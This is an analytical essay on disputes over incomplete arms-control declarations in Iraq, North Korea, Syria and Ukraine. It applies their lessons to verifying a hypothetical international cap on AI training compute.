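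The opinion is dated 7 December, the same date as the letter that accompanied Iraq's declaration, and Yoo wrote that his office had not reviewed the declaration. He added that the US president could determine whether Iraq was in material breach, although paragraph 4 referred the question to the Council. The government therefore had legal advice, before any American official had read the declaration, that one omission would be enough and that it could decide for itself whether there was one.

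### Twelve days in December

The declaration was about 12,000 pages long and reached the UN on 8 December. Council members received the working version one day before Blix gave them his first assessment on 19 December.

US Secretary of State Colin Powell called Iraq's declaration "a catalogue of recycled information and flagrant omissions" that same day (PBS, 2002). The US State Department's *Illustrative Examples of Omissions From the Iraqi Declaration* (2002) listed gaps under eight headings. On 20 December, the White House's *Global Message* (2002) called the gaps "material omissions that constitute another material breach".

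Several items on the list came from UN inspectors who had left Iraq in 1998. The inspectors could not account for 550 artillery shells filled with mustard gas, for example, or for 2,160 kilograms of nutrients used to grow bacteria. The U.S. State Department calculated that the nutrients were enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax. It also noted that the declaration did not resolve old questions about the nerve agent VX, and asked what the Iraqi regime was trying to hide.

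Inspectors drew a more cautious conclusion from the same gaps. Blix (2002), in *Notes for briefing the Security Council regarding inspections in Iraq*, said that most of the issues were open because Iraq had not supplied supporting evidence, and only a few because other information contradicted its account. He could neither confirm nor disprove Iraq's claim that it had no such weapons, and he planned to ask for clarifications. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, said it could take some time to establish whether the declaration was true. Even the ambassador of Britain, Washington's closest ally, who had "no doubt" that there were omissions, wanted the inspectors to begin hard questioning, according to UN News' *Security Council decides to hold further talks on Iraqi arms dossier* (2002).

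Missing paperwork was weak evidence that Iraq still had weapons, because a government that had destroyed its weapons in secret would also lack records of doing so. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer thought there was a 50% chance that Iraq still had weapons, and that gaps in its records were certain if it did and 90% likely if it did not. Seeing the gaps should then have raised the observer's estimate only to about 53%.

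Other parts of the declaration were more useful, and inspectors found a real violation in them. Iraq reported that its Al Samoud missile had exceeded the 150-kilometre limit in 13 tests, with a longest flight of 183 kilometres. UN experts studied the missile, the UN ordered Iraq to destroy its stock, and Iraq began doing so in early March 2003.

### What was missing and what was hidden

The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, which the US government set up to search for the weapons, found no stockpiles apart from a few old, abandoned chemical munitions. Its report *Regime Strategic Intent* found that in 1991 Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and secretly destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. Iraq also appeared to have destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. Charles Duelfer, who led the work, presented the conclusions to the US Senate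 in October 2004, according to the Arms Control Association's *Duelfer Disproves U.S. WMD Claims*.

But the declaration did contain omissions. Iraq's intelligence service had run secret laboratories, never declared to the UN, to test chemicals and poisons. Iraqi officials also knowingly gave the UN a false account of how they had disposed of their biological agents, and kept to it until the war. Washington was therefore right that the declaration was incomplete, which on Yoo's reading was enough for a breach, but it was wrong about what Iraq was hiding.

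An earlier dispute shows how a false statement can conceal something other than weapons. Iraq said that 15 missile warheads had arrived at a place called Nibai on 8 July 1991 and that its men had destroyed them the next day. UNSCOM, the UN commission that inspected Iraq until 1998, checked an aerial photograph from 9 July and saw no warheads and no destruction. Iraq's statement was false, so it was reasonable to ask whether the warheads still existed, but the photograph could not show whether they did. The survey group later judged that Iraq had secretly destroyed its 25 biological warheads, so it apparently had not kept the weapons.

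One item on the American list of omissions, Iraqi efforts to buy uranium from Niger, had no basis. The United States gave the IAEA documents about the supposed deal only in February 2003, about two months after making the charge. On 7 March, in IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*, ElBaradei reported that the documents were not authentic and that the allegations based on them were unfounded. CIA's *Iraq's Reported Interest in Buying Uranium From Niger* (2003), an internal note written four days later, did not dispute this and recorded that the United States had expressed doubts about the documents when it handed them over. An accuser who alleges an omission has to show that there was something to declare. Iraq could not have satisfied Washington without confessing to a purchase that the IAEA found no sign of.

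### Plutonium in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement with the IAEA entered into force on 10 April 1992. On 4 May the country submitted its initial report, a list of its nuclear material. It admitted separating a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams by most accounts, from damaged fuel rods in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples at the plant and had laboratories analyse them. Plutonium contains an isotope that slowly decays into americium. Chemists remove the americium when they purify plutonium, and it then builds up again at a known rate, so the amount in a sample indicates how long ago the plutonium was purified. The samples suggested several rounds of purification over several years, but North Korea had declared only one. The plutonium also didn't match the liquid waste, which suggested that there was more plutonium somewhere.

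The United States gave the IAEA satellite pictures of two structures that were not in North Korea's initial report. The structures looked like nuclear waste stores, and somebody had planted trees to disguise them, according to a United Nations account. Samples from the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had really separated.

Blix, then head of the IAEA, first asked informally to visit the two sites and take samples under an earlier invitation. He did so at a meeting in Vienna that ended on 1 December 1992, where he and North Korea's atomic energy minister discussed the discrepancies. According to the IAEA, the minister replied that taking samples on such a visit would not be "normal". On 9 February 1993 Blix formally requested access. North Korea agreed to keep talking about the discrepancies but would not open the sites, which it called military.

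On 1 April, almost eleven months after the initial report, the IAEA's governing board found North Korea in non-compliance. By then the evidence went beyond a gap in the list. Laboratory results contradicted the list, and North Korea had refused to let inspectors sample the waste, a test that could have cleared it. An honest government might make a mistake in its first inventory, but it would have a strong reason to allow the sampling.

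The finding did not lead inspectors to the missing plutonium. In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply, and a decade later the IAEA still could not verify the 1992 declaration. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The samples proved that the declaration was false but not by how much, and nobody outside the country knows for certain how much plutonium it had in 1992.

### Syria's amendments

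Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a nerve agent attack near Damascus. Its chemical weapons declaration proved badly incomplete. A dedicated OPCW team worked on the gaps from 2014, and Syria responded by repeatedly amending the declaration. The amendments added a plant, research sites, activities with six chemical warfare agents and a substantial quantity of munitions.

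These additions are stronger evidence than anything in the American list on Iraq, because the accused government supplied them itself. A typing error doesn't explain the omission of a production plant, but the additions don't show how much the government left out deliberately.

The team raised 26 issues in all and had resolved seven by the end of 2024. The other 19 involved potentially large quantities of undeclared or unverified agents and munitions, and resolving them at the same rate would have taken about 29 more years. In one case, inspectors detected a chemical at the Barzah research centre in November 2018 that belonged to a group that includes ingredients and breakdown products of nerve agents. Syria had still not explained it six years later.

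The members eventually lost patience. In July 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to take a set of steps, including making a full declaration. Syria completed none of the steps that concerned its declaration, and in April 2021 the members suspended its voting rights. That was a mild penalty for a government that had used chemical weapons, and the concealment continued.

President Bashar al-Assad fled Syria on 8 December 2024. The OPCW wrote to the Syrian authorities the next day to remind them of their obligations, and its Director-General visited Damascus on 8 February 2025 at the new foreign minister's invitation. According to the OPCW (2025), his delegation included members of the team that identifies who has used chemical weapons, a team the old government had never allowed into the country.

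Later in 2025, inspectors began to visit places that Assad's officials had never declared, collect documents and interview people who had worked in the programme. News outlets reported that April that the OPCW estimated there were more than 100 suspected sites, several times as many as Syria had declared. Some may prove unrelated to chemical weapons. Syria's new leaders have little reason to defend Assad's declaration, which makes their cooperation valuable, but they may also be willing to let him be blamed for every suspicious site.

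### Russia's complaint about Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and soon afterwards accused Ukraine and the United States of military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories. In September it raised the charge at a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members. In October it complained to the Security Council under Article VI of the convention, an article no member had used before.

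The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and its text requires no declarations. Members instead agreed at a conference to exchange yearly reports, starting in 1987, on matters such as high-security laboratories, unusual outbreaks and defensive research. Only about half of them submit these reports.

Russia complained that the work was missing from American and Ukrainian declarations, but this seems to have been a supporting argument. Its main case rested on contracts and laboratory papers that it said it had obtained in Ukraine, the germs the laboratories kept, and an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone. The United States replied that it had openly paid for disease control and laboratory safety at 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites. Laboratories that diagnose anthrax have to keep some anthrax, so the samples alone could not show whether the work was for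 weapons or disease control.

The September meeting ended without agreement. On 2 November the Security Council voted on a Russian proposal for a commission to investigate. The proposal needed nine votes and received two, from Russia and China. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. UN disarmament officials had told the Council that they knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine and had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate one.

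Russia persuaded almost no other government to support its commission, but the vote does not show what the ten abstaining governments believed about the laboratories. Because no inspectorate existed to examine the charge, Russia could keep repeating it, and Ukraine had no neutral finding to cite in reply.

### What made a discrepancy useful

| | Iraq | North Korea | Syria | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
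| Declared | Past weapons, missiles and civilian work | Nuclear material and sites | Chemical weapons and sites | Voluntary yearly returns |
| Missing | Proof of destruction, secret laboratories | Plutonium, two suspected waste stores | A production plant, research sites, agents, munitions | Joint work with the United States, according to Russia |
| Accuser | United States and Britain | IAEA, using American images | OPCW staff and Western governments | Russia |
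| Judge | Inspectors and the Security Council, but Washington did not wait | IAEA board | OPCW members | Security Council, without inspectors |
| Omission a breach in itself? | Yes, on Washington's reading | The board acted after a refusal of access | Yes, but Syria had repeated chances to amend | No |
| What proved true | Omissions, but no stockpiles | Undeclared plutonium work, amount unknown | Extensive concealment | No public proof of weapons, no independent inspection |

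The most useful discrepancies were those an honest government was unlikely to produce. If a country that had declared everything had only a 2% chance of getting North Korea's sample results, and one that was hiding plutonium had a 90% chance, the results would raise a 50% suspicion of hidden plutonium to about 98%. The gaps in Iraq's paperwork were weaker evidence because an honest government was almost as likely to produce them as one that was hiding something.

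Competent judges were not enough to prevent the invasion of Iraq. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that 218 inspections at 141 Iraqi sites had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. It was right, but the invasion began 13 days later. An agreement cannot force a powerful government to wait for the judge's finding, but it can make that finding a condition for any penalty, so that a government which acts without it is plainly outside the agreement.

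More time would have helped the inspectors in Iraq, who were far from finished. UN News' *Iraq cooperating but needs to do more on 'substance'* (2003) reported Blix's account that Iraq had given prompt access to every site but one, but too little help with unanswered questions. In Syria, however, time mainly helped the government that was hiding something. The difference suggests that a country should get time to explain a discrepancy as long as it lets inspectors look, and much less time once it refuses.

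It is harder to decide whether an omission should itself be a breach. A cheating country could leave out its most important site without penalty if omissions had no consequences, but treating every omission as a material breach would let an accuser end the agreement over a single one, and a large country will almost always have one. A middle course is to treat an omission as a lesser violation that the country must correct, and to allow the agreement to end only when the country refuses access or fails to correct the omission, or when inspectors confirm a forbidden activity.

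### Would another pretext have done as well?

A sceptic could reply that none of this drafting matters, because a government that wants a confrontation will find a reason for one. The case of Iraq supports this view. The US Congress authorised the use of force in October 2002, before resolution 1441 was adopted. The resolution's first paragraph found Iraq in material breach of older obligations, and Yoo's opinion held that those breaches authorised force without any new declaration. Washington could still have cited those breaches if Iraq had submitted a flawless document.

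The Ukrainian case supports the same conclusion. Russia had already invaded when it complained, so the gaps in Ukraine's yearly declarations cannot have caused the war. Russia also had plenty of other material for its accusation. Leaving something out of a declaration did not breach the treaty.

But some pretexts persuade other governments better than others, and some accusers care about that. The United States and Britain spent weeks seeking a second resolution. Their draft, which CBS News published, cited both the false statements and a failure to cooperate, so they did not rely on omissions alone before the Council. They never put it to a vote because they lacked support. The invasion went ahead without the Council's approval and with fewer allies than in 1991. A stricter paragraph 4 would probably not have prevented the war, but it might have made the American case somewhat harder to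 present in December, when the inspectors had barely begun.

Four cases can't establish how large such effects are, and these four are all famous disputes, which leaves out discrepancies that officials settled quietly. South Africa is a counterexample. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and admitted this only in 1993. It then gave the IAEA records and access, and the inspectors found no sign that its inventory was incomplete. Its declaration is rarely remembered as a crisis, even though South Africa, like Iraq, had destroyed its weapons before inspectors arrived.

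The possible causes are also hard to separate. North Korea's case had physical evidence, months of talks and a technical judge, and it is impossible to say which mattered most. The outcome is more certain for Iraq than for North Korea, because American troops occupied Iraq and could search it, whereas no inspectors have had that freedom in North Korea. None of the four cases involved two equally powerful countries accusing each other under an agreement that bound them both. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution, so the Council could not judge disputes between them, and an AI agreement would need its own judge.

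### A training run that exceeds its notice

Suppose the 30-day run on 20,000 H100-equivalents from the earlier example continues for another 15 days because the model is still improving, and nobody files an amendment. The total reaches 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the cap of 10^26 but about 50% more than the 2 × 10^25 the government declared.

A rival that sees the site is still busy can truthfully announce that the notice was false. If the agreement made every false statement a material breach, the rival could withdraw from it immediately, even though the run had used less than a third of what the cap allows.

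The rival might also claim that the company had broken the cap, but that is a separate charge and needs its own evidence. The declared chips would take about 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. The company would have needed about 64,000 chips to get there in 45 days, so the rival should have to explain why it thinks another 44,000 were used for the same model.

Exceeding a declared training plan is weak evidence of cheating because honest engineers also extend training. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 declared runs, ten secretly break the cap. If all ten overrun their notices and so do 20% of the 990 lawful runs, only about 5% of the 208 overruns are violations. Inspectors then ask for the records of all 208. If half of the violators refuse and only 1% of the lawful operators do, five of the roughly seven refusals come from violators, so a refusal is much stronger evidence of cheating than an overrun.

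The agreement could require an amended notice within a few days of any overrun beyond an agreed margin, and treat repeated late amendments as a minor violation. There would be a material breach only if the agency found that the run exceeded the cap, or was refused permission to check. Negotiators should specify whether each condition is sufficient alone, to prevent later disputes over the wording. The agency must also be free to publish its finding.

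Delay is a greater problem for AI than it was for plutonium. North Korea's case took eleven months, but a run at a site with 100,000 chips can pass 10^26 FLOP in about a month. Inspectors may need the power to pause an overrunning job while they read its logs. A hostile rival could abuse that power by raising doubts about every large run, so the pause should be short. At $2 per chip-hour, losing the use of 20,000 chips for ten days would cost the company about $10 million.

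The company would also need records to show the inspectors. To free storage, engineers routinely delete the logs and saved copies of failed attempts. If they had done so here, the company might be unable to prove that a missing week of computation was lost to a crash and not used to train a second model. It would be in much the same position as the Iraqi officials who had destroyed weapons without keeping records. A duty to keep the logs of every declared run for a few years would be a small burden, but it would have to apply from the first day, because nobody can recreate deleted logs after an accusation.
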